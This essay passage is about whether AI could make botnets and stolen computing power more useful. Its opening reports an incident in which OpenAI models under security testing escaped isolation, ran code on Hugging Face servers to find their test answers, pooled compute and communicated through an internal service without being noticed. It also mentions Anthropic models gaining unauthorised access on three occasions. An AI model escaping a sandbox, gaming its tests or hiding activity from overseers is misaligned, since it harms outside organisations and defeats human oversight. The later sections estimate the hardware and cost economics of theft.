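OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more serious incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated during security tests got onto the internet and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were mainly looking for the answers to their tests. Agents on separate tasks also pooled the computing power that OpenAI had given each of them, but OpenAI doesn't report that they put any heavy workload on Hugging Face's machines.

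The first visible sign of the agents' activity came on 4 July, when it overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services and caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the service, but the people in charge of the repair didn't realise that the agents had been communicating through it. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the wider intrusion, eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face.

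### Better attackers, better chips and cheaper models

AI may make it easier to break into machines. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems on three occasions. An AI attacker could find new hosts quickly and adapt to each one, while Smominru's worm could only repeat its programmed steps. It might also be better at keeping a miner or a model running. Most of Smominru's hosts seem to have done no work, and getting them all working could alone have raised the botnet's output about fourteenfold. But defenders can use the same models to find infections and repair weaknesses, and *Algorithmic perfection* mentions research suggesting that attackers won't gain a large advantage overall.

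Home hardware has improved even more. Suppose a thief infects 10,000 gaming computers that each have an RTX 4090. Running at full load around the clock, they would match about 1,700 H100s. If they are on for five hours a day and the thief uses them only during the one hour when nobody is playing, that falls to about 70. This is still many times Smominru's computing power, with a fiftieth as many hosts. But most home computers have a much weaker graphics card or none, so a thief who spread malware at random would have to infect far more than 10,000 computers to get 10,000 RTX 4090s. The cards could mine cryptocurrency or run small models, but home internet connections would make it hard to train anything large on them.

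AI models are also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI expects better methods and hardware to keep models trained over the internet from falling far behind the best ones, even though their training uses much less computing power. If small models keep improving, a hijacked computer could do work that once needed a data centre.

But greater efficiency also makes inference cheaper to buy, so there is less reason to steal it. If a provider charged four hundredths of a cent per answer, a customer could buy 250,000 answers for $100 from a fast, reliable and legal service. A thief would have to get as many answers from a botnet for less than $100, including the value of the time spent replacing lost hosts. Stolen machines make more sense for someone whom providers would refuse to serve, or who wants to run a model without leaving records at an AI company. Even then, that person could run a small model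 on their own computer, so a botnet would be useful only if one or two machines weren't enough.
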